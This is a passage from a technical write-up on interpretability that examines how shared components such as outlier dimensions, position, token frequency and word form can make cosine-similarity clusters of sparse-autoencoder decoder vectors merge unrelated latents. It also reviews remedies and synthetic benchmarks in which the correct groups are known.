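Timkey and van Schijndel did this for four transformers with 768 coordinates each: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through each model, drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens and averaged each coordinate's contribution. They also deleted the top coordinates, recomputed all the similarities and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained ($r^2$). This second measurement matters more for clustering.

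| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 0.466 | 37.4% | 72.3% | 71% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

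For comparison, in the older word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate contributes more than about 11%.

The last two columns correspond to the two cases above. In layer 7 of GPT-2, three coordinates contribute almost three quarters of the average similarity, but the other 765 still account for most of the differences between pairs. The outlier dimensions there act largely like a shared component, raising all similarities together. In GPT-2's last layer and in BERT, they also determine which tokens count as similar.

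A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity while having little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting a dominant coordinate to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

### From activations to decoder vectors

All of these measurements are of activations, not decoder vectors. An SAE has a constant offset $b$ that can absorb whatever part of an outlier dimension is the same on every token, so the decoder vectors only have to represent the part that varies.

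Training may be slow to move the offset to the average activation. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) measured the ratio of the average activation's size to the size of the variation around it, $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, across 454 combinations of model and layer. Where γ is high, latents whose encoder vectors point away from the average start out dead, and they can revive only as the offset slowly moves towards the average. The encoder vectors of the surviving latents therefore lean towards the average. If the decoder starts as a copy of the encoder, as is common, the surviving decoder vectors lean that way too.

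But this lean is small. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a weight of about 0.036 on the average vector, and even the few latents most aligned with it would have about 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the cosine similarity between any two of them. Any larger shared component would have to come from training. Simon and colleagues found the problem mainly in vision and biology models. They could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their main comparison, and GPT-2 had a γ below 1.

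GPT-2 looks mild here and severe in the table above partly because the studies measure different things. Simon and colleagues rescale each token's activation before computing γ, and they look for coordinates that are large on every token. GPT-2's largest values occur on particular tokens, especially the first one in the text. An offset that is the same for every token can't reproduce those values, so the decoder vectors have to represent them.

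In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. These layers have massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. As a result, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these layers. The paper reports the squared cosine between each latent's decoder vector and PC1, which equals the fraction $s$ in the formula when decoder vectors have length 1.

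For most latents $s$ was below 0.01, so PC1 contributes very little to their similarity. In each SAE, 38 to 106 latents (about 1% of those alive) were partly aligned with PC1 and reconstructed it jointly. Five of the ten dictionaries had one or two latents with $s$ of at least 0.6, and the other five had none. Real dictionaries can therefore contain a component shared by only a small subset of latents, which is the case that can reorder neighbours.

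It is less clear whether the shared PC1 component is strong enough to cause false merges. In GPT-2, the partly aligned latents had $s$ between 0.01 and 0.3. Even at the top of that range, two vectors reach a merge threshold of τ = 0.5 only if the parts left after removing PC1 have a cosine similarity of 0.29, which is 8 standard deviations above the value expected by chance. At τ = 0.3, PC1 could link such a pair almost by itself.

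Cosine similarity tends to be lower when several of these latents are active together to reconstruct PC1. The parts of their decoder vectors outside PC1 then have to cancel, so these remainders tend to point away from each other. If five latents with $s$ = 0.2 did this with equal activations, the average similarity would be −0.25 between their remainders and exactly zero between their full vectors.

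The clearest evidence that PC1 can make unrelated decoder vectors look related comes from comparing training runs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. They took the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model's predictions most, matched them between two runs by decoder cosine, and then removed PC1 from both members of each pair. The average similarity of what remained was only 0.165, so much of the original similarity came from PC1. These pairs come from two different dictionaries, so applying the result to false merges within one dictionary requires a small inference.

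The number of latents with some weight on PC1 also depends on the type of SAE. The figures above are for TopK SAEs, which don't penalize large activations. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the sum of activations to the GPT-2 SAE, the number of latents with $s$ between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to 1,307, in a dictionary of 3,072. This brought the dictionary closer to the case where all latents share a component. The penalty also made the latents more reproducible from run to run, so the result isn't clearly worse overall. Penalties of this kind are common in older SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

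### How uneven are real dictionaries?

The chance baseline wrongly assumes that decoder vectors point in all directions equally. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, computed the covariance matrix of the unit-length decoder vectors in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the variance along each principal direction, and for random vectors they would be nearly equal. In Gemma 2 2B they fell roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in the first and last layers. In layer 12 the first direction therefore has about nine times as much variance as the hundredth.

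This widens the range of chance similarities, but only a little. For vectors drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Li and colleagues fitted the power law to the 100 largest eigenvalues. If it held for all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation of cosine similarity would rise from 0.021 to about 0.029. A similarity of 0.5 would still be 17 standard deviations from the mean, so this kind of general unevenness can't explain links at τ = 0.5.

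However, the covariance spectrum can miss shared components that cause false merges. A covariance matrix leaves out the mean, so a component that every latent shares equally wouldn't appear in it. A component shared by a small group would appear, but not prominently. If 100 of the 16,000 latents each had $s = 0.45$ on some direction, that direction would rank only about twelfth on that power law, even though it could raise every similarity within the group to nearly 0.5.

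Dictionaries may not inherit their shape from the model. Li and colleagues found the power law much less pronounced in the activations than in the decoder vectors, and they did not determine its origin.

The evidence for another reported irregularity, two clusters in an SAE's weights, is weaker than later accounts suggest. The original account, in an appendix to OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), concerns encoder vectors. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, credit OpenAI with finding the clusters in the SAE's weights, but they looked for similar clusters in their own decoder matrices and found none.

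Gao and colleagues decomposed the encoder matrix into its principal directions, sorted the latents by which directions they used, and found two groups that they describe as fuzzily separated. About a quarter of the latents lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and the rest lay mostly in the remaining three quarters. The smaller group had longer encoder vectors and responded to a narrower range of tokens. They add that the difference in length may have helped the decomposition separate the groups.

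O'Neill and colleagues changed nearly every condition that could affect the result. They used decoder vectors, which their training procedure keeps at length 1, so differences in length could not influence the decomposition. Their SAEs reconstruct standardised embeddings of scientific abstracts, with one vector per abstract. Encoder and decoder vectors are also far from interchangeable. In one of their SAEs, the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent had an average cosine similarity of 0.57. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the original finding, and the original finding provides little evidence about decoder clusters.

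Even if decoder vectors did fall into two such groups, this would affect clustering only slightly. In GPT-2, the smaller group would occupy 192 dimensions, where the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.072. Unrelated vectors reach a cosine similarity of 0.5 when they have a large weight on the same direction or the same few directions, not when they only share a subspace with hundreds of dimensions.

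### Removing the shared part

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average decoder vector from all of them. If every latent has the same component and the remainders average to zero, this removes the component. If only 1% of the latents have it, the average contains only 1% of it, and the similarity between two latents with $s$ = 0.45 falls only to 0.445. If half the latents have it, subtraction lowers the similarity between them from 0.45 to 0.17, but it also gives the other latents a small shared component, which raises the similarity between them from zero to 0.10. If equally many vectors point each way along the shared direction, their average along it is zero and subtraction changes nothing.

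Removing the dictionary's leading principal components deals with that last case, because these components reflect spread in either direction. But it is hard to choose how many to remove. Removing ten would leave the twelfth-ranked component above in place. The leading components may also carry content. Li and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, latents active on code and mathematics lie apart from those active on English text, and a leading component could well capture a broad contrast like this.

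A third option is to rescale the coordinates, usually by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This suits outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates by definition, but does little against a direction spread over hundreds of ordinary coordinates.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared these remedies on activations by checking how well cosine similarities agreed with human ratings of word similarity in four standard collections. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising every coordinate worked best and helped in all layers except the early ones of BERT. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary so much that they still dominated. Subtracting the mean and removing seven principal components generally helped, but agreement was poor in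 the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa. Decoder vectors have no human ratings, so a researcher who cleans a dictionary this way has no comparable way to tell how much to remove.

Every one of these remedies can also damage a correct cluster. The weekday circles found by Engels and colleagues share an intensity axis, which any automatic procedure would mistake for an unwanted shared component. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with five evenly spaced latents that have half their squared length on such an axis. Neighbours then have a cosine similarity of 0.65, so the five form one cluster at τ = 0.5. Removing the axis lowers that similarity to 0.31 and splits the cluster into five single latents. Seven evenly spaced latents would stay in one cluster, because their neighbours would still have a similarity of 0.62.

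Rescaling can break up those seven as well. If the circle lies in the plane of two coordinates and rescaling doubles one relative to the other, the circle becomes an ellipse and the decoder vectors move closer to its long axis. Three of the seven gaps between neighbouring days then exceed 60 degrees, so at τ = 0.5 the days split into one single day and two groups of three.

Keeping the unwanted component out of the dictionary from the start seems better. Subtracting the average activation before training, which Simon and colleagues recommend wherever γ is high, removes constant offsets. It doesn't remove PC1 as Delisle and Tan define it, because they compute that direction after centring. Leaving out the first token works for some models. It reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Gao and colleagues scale every activation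 to the same length before training, which reduces the influence of the first token without discarding it.

Delisle and Tan propose removing PC1 from the activations, training the SAE on what is left, and adding PC1 back to the reconstruction. Giving a decoder vector weight on PC1 then no longer helps the SAE reconstruct its training data. In the models with the strongest PC1, this also reduced error outside PC1 by up to 34% and damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%, at the same sparsity. Projecting PC1 out of a finished dictionary takes less compute, but it leaves behind the remainders of the partly aligned latents, which hardly ever recur from one training run to the next. Dropping those latents before clustering would remove about 1% of a TopK dictionary, but over 40% of the dictionary in the GPT-2 SAE with the added penalty.

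None of the work on PC1 tested whether removing it improves the clusters. If a variable has real weight on PC1, removal would delete that part of the variable. Any other direction that a few hundred latents happen to share would remain.

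## Position, token frequency and word form as reasons for similarity

Unrelated decoder vectors can be similar because they share a direction that carries ordinary information about many tokens, such as a token's position in the text, its frequency or its spelling, even if that direction isn't an oversized coordinate. Researchers have found position information in decoder vectors themselves, but they have measured token frequency and word length almost entirely in activations and word embeddings.

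### Latents that track position

Gao and colleagues inspected the most frequently active latents in various SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, all trained on 64-token passages. The top two were the same in every SAE. One is active on about 40% of tokens and activates more strongly later in the passage. The other is active on about 35% and activates more strongly near the beginning, except on the first token. The third most frequently active latent responds to that first token, where its activation is typically between 14.6 and 14.8. It is also weakly active on many later tokens for no visible reason. Gao and colleagues attribute this weak activity to interference.

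Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, searched for position latents among the dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They projected the residual stream onto each latent's decoder vector at every token of 5,000 1,024-token passages. They then computed the rank correlation ρ between this projection and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the passage. They classed a latent as a position latent if |ρ| was above 0.4 for any of these distances. Latents for position in the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole passage appeared throughout the model.

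The measure is directly relevant to clustering because it uses the decoder vector and ignores whether the latent is active. But ρ can be high even when position makes up little of the vector. Suppose 1% of a decoder vector's squared length lies along a position direction, and the standard deviation of the activations is ten times as large along that direction as along the rest of the vector. The correlation with position would then be about 0.7, but position would add only 0.01 to the cosine similarity between two such vectors.

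A group of position latents is a correct cluster if its members cover the range of one distance, as the character counters in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. Latents for sentence and paragraph position are harder to judge. Sun and colleagues found that latents with a high ρ for full stops tend to have a high ρ for line breaks too, since the two boundaries often coincide, and they suspect that some of these latents mix two underlying directions. A cluster of them would join what most people would call two variables. But the two distances are far from independent, so they don't meet the separability condition of Engels and colleagues, and under the definition they could count as one irreducible feature. Whether this is a false merge therefore depends on how strictly one applies the definition.

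Position latents can also cause merges between latents that have nothing to do with position. For example, two latents for unrelated topics might each have a positive component along a position direction that accounts for 30% of their squared length. If their vectors are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is 0.3, too low for a link at τ = 0.5. But a latent that points exactly along the position direction has a similarity of √0.3 ≈ 0.55 with each, so it links to both, and chaining puts all three in one cluster. Any other latent would join them if it had a positive component along that direction that accounted for more than a quarter of its squared length.

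How often this happens is unknown, because Sun and colleagues didn't test the latents that are active on fewer tokens, which include most latents for specific topics. Researchers can easily guard against it by setting the dense latents aside before clustering and examining them separately. Complete linkage would also prevent this merge, but it would split real circles too.

### Opposite pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs whose decoder vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine close to −1. Gao and colleagues often found such pairs among the ten densest latents in GPT-2. The first-token latent always seemed to have an opposite, and so did a latent for repetitive text such as series of dates or chapter numbers. The less active latent in each pair looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjecture that it is a symptom of failed optimisation and only cancels spurious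 activations of the more active one.

Sun and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder vectors point in nearly the opposite direction. They multiplied each latent's encoder and decoder cosine similarities with every other latent and took the largest product as its score. Most of these frequently active latents scored above 0.9, which requires both similarities to exceed 0.9 in absolute value. The result held in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and for two types of SAE. They interpret each pair as two latents that together represent one line.

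To test whether dense latents are an accident of training, they removed the latents' subspace from the layer-25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. Almost no dense latents appeared, but removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that the dense directions are present in the model's activations. It doesn't show that both latents in every pair are meaningful, so Gao and colleagues could still be right about the less active ones.

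Signed cosine similarity separates two latents that point in opposite directions along a position axis, such as "early in the passage" and "late in the passage", but it can also create a false merge around each. Topic latents whose decoder vectors have a component towards "early" or "late" can cluster with the early or late latent, respectively. A rule that ignores the sign puts all of these latents in one cluster.

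The leading principal component of the activations seems less likely to cause false merges among dense latents. In Gemma 2 2B, one opposite pair of latents reconstructs most of it, while the other dense latents have little weight even on the top five components. Some dense latents also point nearly along the SAE's constant offset $b$. If one SAE had several of these, clustering could link them for that reason alone, but Sun and colleagues plotted all layers together, so each SAE may have at most two.

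Some opposite pairs have no fixed meaning. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a second language model judge which half of the pair each continuation matched, based on examples of both. For the pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If a cluster contains latents like these, a label based on examples from several texts will be vague, and one based on examples from a single text will be misleadingly precise.

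### Token frequency

Token frequency is how often a token occurs in text, and activation frequency is how often a latent is active. The two can differ a lot. A latent for the start of a passage is often active, on both common and rare tokens, whereas a latent for one unusual use of "the" may rarely be active.

A false merge by token frequency would join, say, a latent for a rare mineral with a latent for a rare surname because both decoder vectors contain a direction for "uncommon token". Such directions exist in older word embeddings. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) examined several sets of these embeddings and found that all words share a common vector, whose length is between a sixth and a half of the average word vector's. That corresponds to a shared fraction $s$ of roughly 0.03 to 0.25 in the formula for shared components. The paper's plots show that, after this vector is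 subtracted, the top two principal components track word frequency.

Their remedy is to subtract the common vector and remove a few top components, about one for every hundred dimensions. To test it, they grouped words into known categories, such as animals, and measured purity, the percentage of words grouped correctly.

| Word collection | Word2Vec, before | Word2Vec, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
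|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 54.4 | 57.7 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| ESSLLI | 75.0 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Battig | 72.0 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

Removing shared directions can therefore improve clusters considerably or have no effect. Any improvement can't be attributed to removing frequency information alone, because the procedure also removes the common vector and anything else the top components encode.

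In transformers, the evidence concerns outlier dimensions. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, passed Wikipedia text through BERT and correlated the size of two outlier coordinates with how often each input token occurs in data like BERT's training text. Both correlations were much higher than those for random coordinates, though one was strongest in layers 4 to 6, while the other was strongest in the first layers and disappeared towards the end. RoBERTa had a similar pair of coordinates.

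The frequency of the predicted token also matters on the output side. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layers of each of eight newer models. Setting the 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B to zero lowered the rank correlation between a token's frequency in text and how often the model predicted it from 0.70 to 0.53. When they kept only those 36, the model predicted just 195 different tokens across 50,000 passages, and "the" made up almost a third of the predictions. Five of the eight models behaved roughly like this, while OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and Stable-12B deviated in various ways.

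The direction of the effect also varies between studies. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicts common tokens more often when its outliers are disabled, the opposite of what happens in Pythia. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the discrepancy.

These results are only indirect evidence about decoder vectors. The dimensions that Macocco and colleagues describe are large on most inputs, so much of their size may end up in an SAE's offset rather than in its decoder vectors. Most of them also aren't outliers in earlier layers, so we can infer little from them about an SAE trained on a middle layer.

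Token frequency may affect which latents an SAE learns more than it affects the direction they share. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), SAEs are organised around the most common short token sequences in the input. The more frequent a sequence is, the lower the reconstruction error and the fewer latents are active on it. A common word may then get several latents. These are likely to cluster because they concern the same word, not because the word is common.

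None of this work tests whether token frequency raises cosine similarity between decoder vectors. In the closest measurement, Li and colleagues computed where each decoder vector of a Gemma 2 2B SAE lies among the principal components of the activations. When the latents are sorted by how often they activate, about a third of them, at one end of the ordering, lean towards the earlier components. But activation frequency is not token frequency, and the effect is an average over latents, so it doesn't show whether particular pairs are similar.

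This would not be hard to test directly. For each latent that responds to only a few tokens, a researcher could average the log frequency of those tokens. They could then fit a linear model that predicts this average from the decoder vector, using half of these latents, and test it on the other half. Accurate predictions would show that the dictionary has a frequency direction, and the squared weights of the decoder vectors on that direction would show whether it is strong enough to link the latents.

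### Rarely active latents

The best-known example suggests that latents with a similar activation frequency need not have similar decoder vectors. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder vectors of these rare latents were nearly identical, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of the rare latents were active together.

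The decoder vectors of these features pointed in many different directions, and no single direction explained much of their variance, so clustering by decoder vectors would not have joined them. Clustering by encoder vectors would have put more than half the dictionary into one meaningless cluster, and clustering by co-activation might have done the same.

A commenter on the post suggested that these latents may be in the process of dying, an explanation Nanda found persuasive. When such a latent activates, the sparsity penalty pushes its encoder vector towards the direction that keeps it inactive on most inputs, and that direction is the same for all of these latents. The decoder vector is pushed instead towards interfering less with the useful latents, which does not favour a common direction.

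The example shows that latents can share an activation frequency without sharing a decoder direction, but the pattern may not be general. A second SAE from another random start reproduced the shared encoder direction, but Nanda later found few such latents when training on a two-layer model, at a slightly different point in the network.

Another commenter looked at the remaining latents in the same SAE, those active more than once in 10,000 tokens. The average cosine similarity between their decoder vectors was 0.0026, with a standard deviation of about 0.045, compared with 0 and 0.022 for random directions. These vectors are less evenly spread than random directions, but a component common to all of them could account for only about 0.3% of their squared length, which is far too little to link any of them in a cluster.

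### Several meanings of one word

Word form produces clusters that are easy to recognise but hard to judge. In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, HDBSCAN with cosine distance puts five latents for different uses of "side" into one cluster. Another cluster covers "points" in percentages, scores and directions. A third contains weekday latents and one for "Yesterday". Because "Yesterday" shares both a topic and an ending with "Monday", its membership alone doesn't show which of the two similarities put it in the cluster.

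It isn't surprising that latents for one word have similar decoder vectors. *Tokenized SAEs* compares the residual stream at a token in a text with the residual stream for a single token on its own. The cosine similarity with the closest single token was very high in all models and layers tested, and that closest token was often nearly the same as the one in the text. So much of the activation for "side" is the same whatever sense the word has in a sentence. An SAE could use one latent for the word and another for the sense, but the sparsity penalty favours a single latent that combines both. If the word and the sense contribute equally and different senses are perpendicular, two such latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the word's contribution is twice as long as the sense's, the similarity is 0.8.

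The "side" cluster is arguably correct. The component its latents share reflects information the model does represent, which is the identity of the current word. A smaller SAE might have a single latent for "side" that a larger one splits by sense, in which case the cluster regroups the split latents. The senses could also form a continuum from physical to figurative, which would make them a good candidate for a multidimensional feature.

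But under Engels and colleagues' definition, the case against treating the cluster as one feature seems stronger, unless someone finds a continuum between the word's senses. Once the component common to all uses of the word is removed, only a choice between mutually exclusive senses remains. If each sense has its own direction, the cluster is a false merge for the same reason as a cluster of dog breeds, and altering the model's activations within the cluster's subspace would not move them along a meaningful scale.

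Comparisons with other latents could help show whether the word form caused the senses of "side" to cluster. If removing the word component leaves the physical sense closer to latents for "edge" and "flank" than to the other senses, the word form caused the clustering. If the senses are still nearest to one another, they have something in common besides the word.

### Spelling and word length

In the final layers, decoder vectors can also resemble each other because of how the *next* token is spelled. Sun and colleagues multiplied the decoder vectors of a layer-25 SAE for Gemma 2 2B by the model's output matrix to measure how strongly each latent raises or lowers the score of every token. For 114 latents, only 21 of which were dense, at least 90 of the 100 most raised or most lowered tokens began with the same character.

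Several latents can promote tokens that begin with the same letter. For example, one promotes a broad set of tokens that begin with "b", and another mostly promotes tokens that begin with "br". A cluster of these latents would correctly group them by spelling, or at least group finer and coarser versions of one feature. Labelling the cluster by the meanings of the words would be a mistake, and a topic latent could join it only because the words it promotes happen to begin with the same letter. Sun and colleagues don't report the cosine similarities, so it is unclear how tightly these latents cluster.

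Word length is a clearer case of a confound, although the evidence comes from activations rather than decoder vectors. Li and colleagues were looking for parallelograms, in which the step from Austria to Vienna matches the step from Switzerland to Bern. They subtracted pairs of decoder vectors and clustered the differences, expecting each cluster to correspond to one relation, such as country to capital, but found mostly noise. They then examined Gemma 2 2B's activations on word pairs with known relations. In layer 0, the first principal component of the differences mainly reflected the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. Vienna is one letter shorter than Austria, but Bern is seven letters shorter than Switzerland, so the two steps point in different directions even though the relation is the same.

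Linear discriminant analysis removed the problem. It compares two covariance matrices, one for variation between the groups ($S_b$) and one for variation within them ($S_w$), and solves

$$S_b v=\lambda S_w v$$

The method keeps only the directions $v$ with a large $\lambda$, which separate the groups well compared with the scatter inside each group. Length differences vary widely among country–capital pairs, so the length direction contributes mostly to $S_w$, gets a small $\lambda$ and is discarded. After this direction was removed, the clusters became much tighter and the parallelograms much more accurate.

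In this experiment, word length hid correct groups instead of creating false ones, but a length direction could just as well make two differences from unrelated relations similar. Li and colleagues analyzed activations and didn't show that decoder vectors contain a length direction strong enough to affect clustering.

Discriminant analysis also requires group labels in advance, which is a serious obstacle to using it to clean a dictionary. Li and colleagues could use it because their relations were already labelled. A researcher who used the clusters themselves as labels would preserve the directions that separate those clusters, including any confound that created them.

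### Checking one cluster

For a single suspicious cluster, a researcher can measure each confound, remove the suspected direction and cluster again.

The measurements need activations on a large sample of text. For position, Sun and colleagues' correlation is a good start, ideally computed once with the projection onto the decoder vector and once with the latent's activation. If a latent responds to legal terms wherever they occur, but the projection onto its decoder vector correlates strongly with position, it is a likely candidate for a false merge. For token frequency, it is enough to average the log frequency of the tokens on which each cluster member is active.

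For token identity, Gao and colleagues provide a useful number. Let $p_v$ be the share of a latent's average squared activation that falls on vocabulary token $v$. The effective number of tokens is

$$m=\exp\left(-\sum_v p_v\log p_v\right)$$

which equals $k$ if the latent is equally active on $k$ tokens. It helps to compute $m$ for each member and again for the whole cluster pooled together. Seven latents that each respond to one weekday have $m=1$ individually and $m=7$ when pooled. Five latents for senses of "side" have $m=1$ both times, because they all respond to the same token. Near-duplicates give the same result, so this number can identify a one-word cluster but can't explain it.

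Small clusters make coincidences likely. On any one measure, five latents chosen at random have a 1 in 16 chance of all falling on the same side of the dictionary's median. With five independent measures, the chance of at least one such coincidence is 28%. A better test compares the cluster with other latents of similar activation frequency, and a correlation is only a reason to go on to the next step.

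One can estimate the suspected direction from data that doesn't depend on the cluster. For position, one can place the same sentences early and late in longer texts and subtract one average activation from the other, so that content cancels out. For a word, a natural choice is the model's activation for the bare token, minus the average over many other tokens. For frequency, one can regress activations on log token frequency, leaving out tokens on which the cluster is active.

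Removing the average direction of a cluster's own decoder vectors would break up almost any cluster. If every pair among five vectors has the same cosine similarity, the remainders have a pairwise cosine similarity of −0.25, whatever the vectors represent.

Given a direction $u$ of length 1, the researcher replaces every decoder vector in the dictionary by

$$d_i'=d_i-(u\cdot d_i)\,u$$

and clusters again with the same rule and threshold. It matters that the whole dictionary takes part, because the most informative outcome is for members to leave and join other latents. Take the legal and cooking latents that shared a direction for "near the start of the document". Once that direction is gone, the cooking latent drops out at τ = 0.5 and the two legal latents find each other, which is strong evidence that the original cluster was a false merge.

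If the cluster remains without that direction, the direction wasn't the reason the latents clustered, though another might be. If the cluster splits into single latents, the result is ambiguous, because a real group of position latents would also split, and so could weekday latents if the removed direction happened to be their intensity axis. Activations can help distinguish these cases. When the same text moves to a different position, the activation of a real position latent should change, while that of a legal latent with some position in its decoder vector should mostly stay the same.

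Removing the strongest position direction may not remove the whole position signal, since character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, takes up about six dimensions. A researcher can check by trying to predict position from the remaining activations, and remove more directions if the prediction still works. It is safer to remove them one at a time and cluster after each, because each removal can also take away part of a real variable.

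## Experiments in which the correct groups are known

Researchers can check clusters against the correct groups in artificial data because they choose which variables the data contains. Only a few such experiments exist for SAEs. Cosine clustering passed the easiest one, and the harder ones mostly test other ways of grouping latents.

### Two circles in perpendicular planes

Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial points in a 10-dimensional space. Each point lay, with equal probability, on one of two circles of radius 1. One circle was in the plane of the first two coordinates, the other was in the plane of the third and fourth, and the remaining six coordinates were always zero. They trained an SAE with 64 latents on these points, and every latent that stayed in use had a decoder vector almost exactly in one of the two planes. Spectral clustering with two clusters then separated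 the latents by plane without a mistake. Reconstructing the data from one cluster at a time recovered the two circles almost exactly.

Almost any clustering rule would have separated these circles. If the 64 latents divide evenly between the circles, neighbours are about 11 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while vectors in different planes have a similarity of about 0. A thresholded graph would find the correct groups at almost any τ between those values. The researchers also supplied the correct number of clusters, which is unknown for a real dictionary.

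The data contained nothing that could cause a false merge. The circles had no direction in common, so unrelated decoder vectors shared no component. Each point lay on only one circle, so no point would lead the SAE to mix circles.

Suppose instead that each data point were the sum of a point on one circle and a point on the other. Two latents, one per plane, could reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, 2 in total. A single latent pointing halfway between them could do the same with an activation of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty would be lower. An SAE with enough latents might then learn many such mixtures. Like the dateline latent, each mixture could link to latents in both planes, so at τ = 0.5 chaining would merge the two circles.

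### Forty-eight shapes in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues built a harder benchmark from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each type, rescaled the 48 shapes to the same average size, and placed them in random directions of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points and varied the number of active latents, $k$, from 3 to 25.

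One experiment tested how compactly an SAE represents a shape by greedily selecting a few decoder vectors. The selection starts with the vector that explains the most variance in the shape, removes what that vector explains, and then picks the vector that explains the most of what is left. The score is the share of the shape's variance that the chosen latents alone reconstruct, using the SAE's own activations.

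Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents $S$, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, reconstructs every point $x$ of the shape:

$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon$$

*Shattering* and *dilution* are both forms of tiling. In shattering, each latent is active on its own patch of the shape, and the patches hardly overlap. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually across the shape. Covering the whole shape therefore takes many partly redundant latents, and no compact group is enough.

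Capture was best near $k=4$. At lower $k$, different shapes shared latents, and at higher $k$, the SAEs moved into dilution. The peak at 4 is a little odd, because the shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions on average (using the paper's list of dimensions and counting a line segment as one), so capturing four of them at once should take about ten active latents.

They then repeated the measurement on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using five SAE designs and sets of prompts that differ mainly in one variable, such as the temperature outside. On average, the score kept rising as they added latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the variable occupies. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

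The prompts about years show that the correct groups in a language model are open to argument even when the prompts are labeled. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit of the year, active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat these as parts of one variable. But a year's last digit gives almost no information about its decade, so these could be two features under the separability condition of Engels and colleagues.

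The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Prieto and colleagues constructed a circle much like the one for months by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. If language models form their circle for months this way, a cluster that contains exactly the twelve months could also be a false merge under the strict definition.

### Why cosine similarity can miss a correct group

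Cosine similarity can fail in all three regimes, mostly by missing links. Under capture, the latents for one shape may be nearly perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues prove that good reconstruction leads to capture if some $n$ decoder vectors span the $n$ dimensions of the shape and all pairs of vectors in the dictionary have absolute cosine similarity below $1/(2n-1)$. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an ideal one. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere. Wherever the theorem guarantees capture of a circle or sphere, a graph thresholded at τ = 0.5 therefore has no links, and each latent forms its own cluster.

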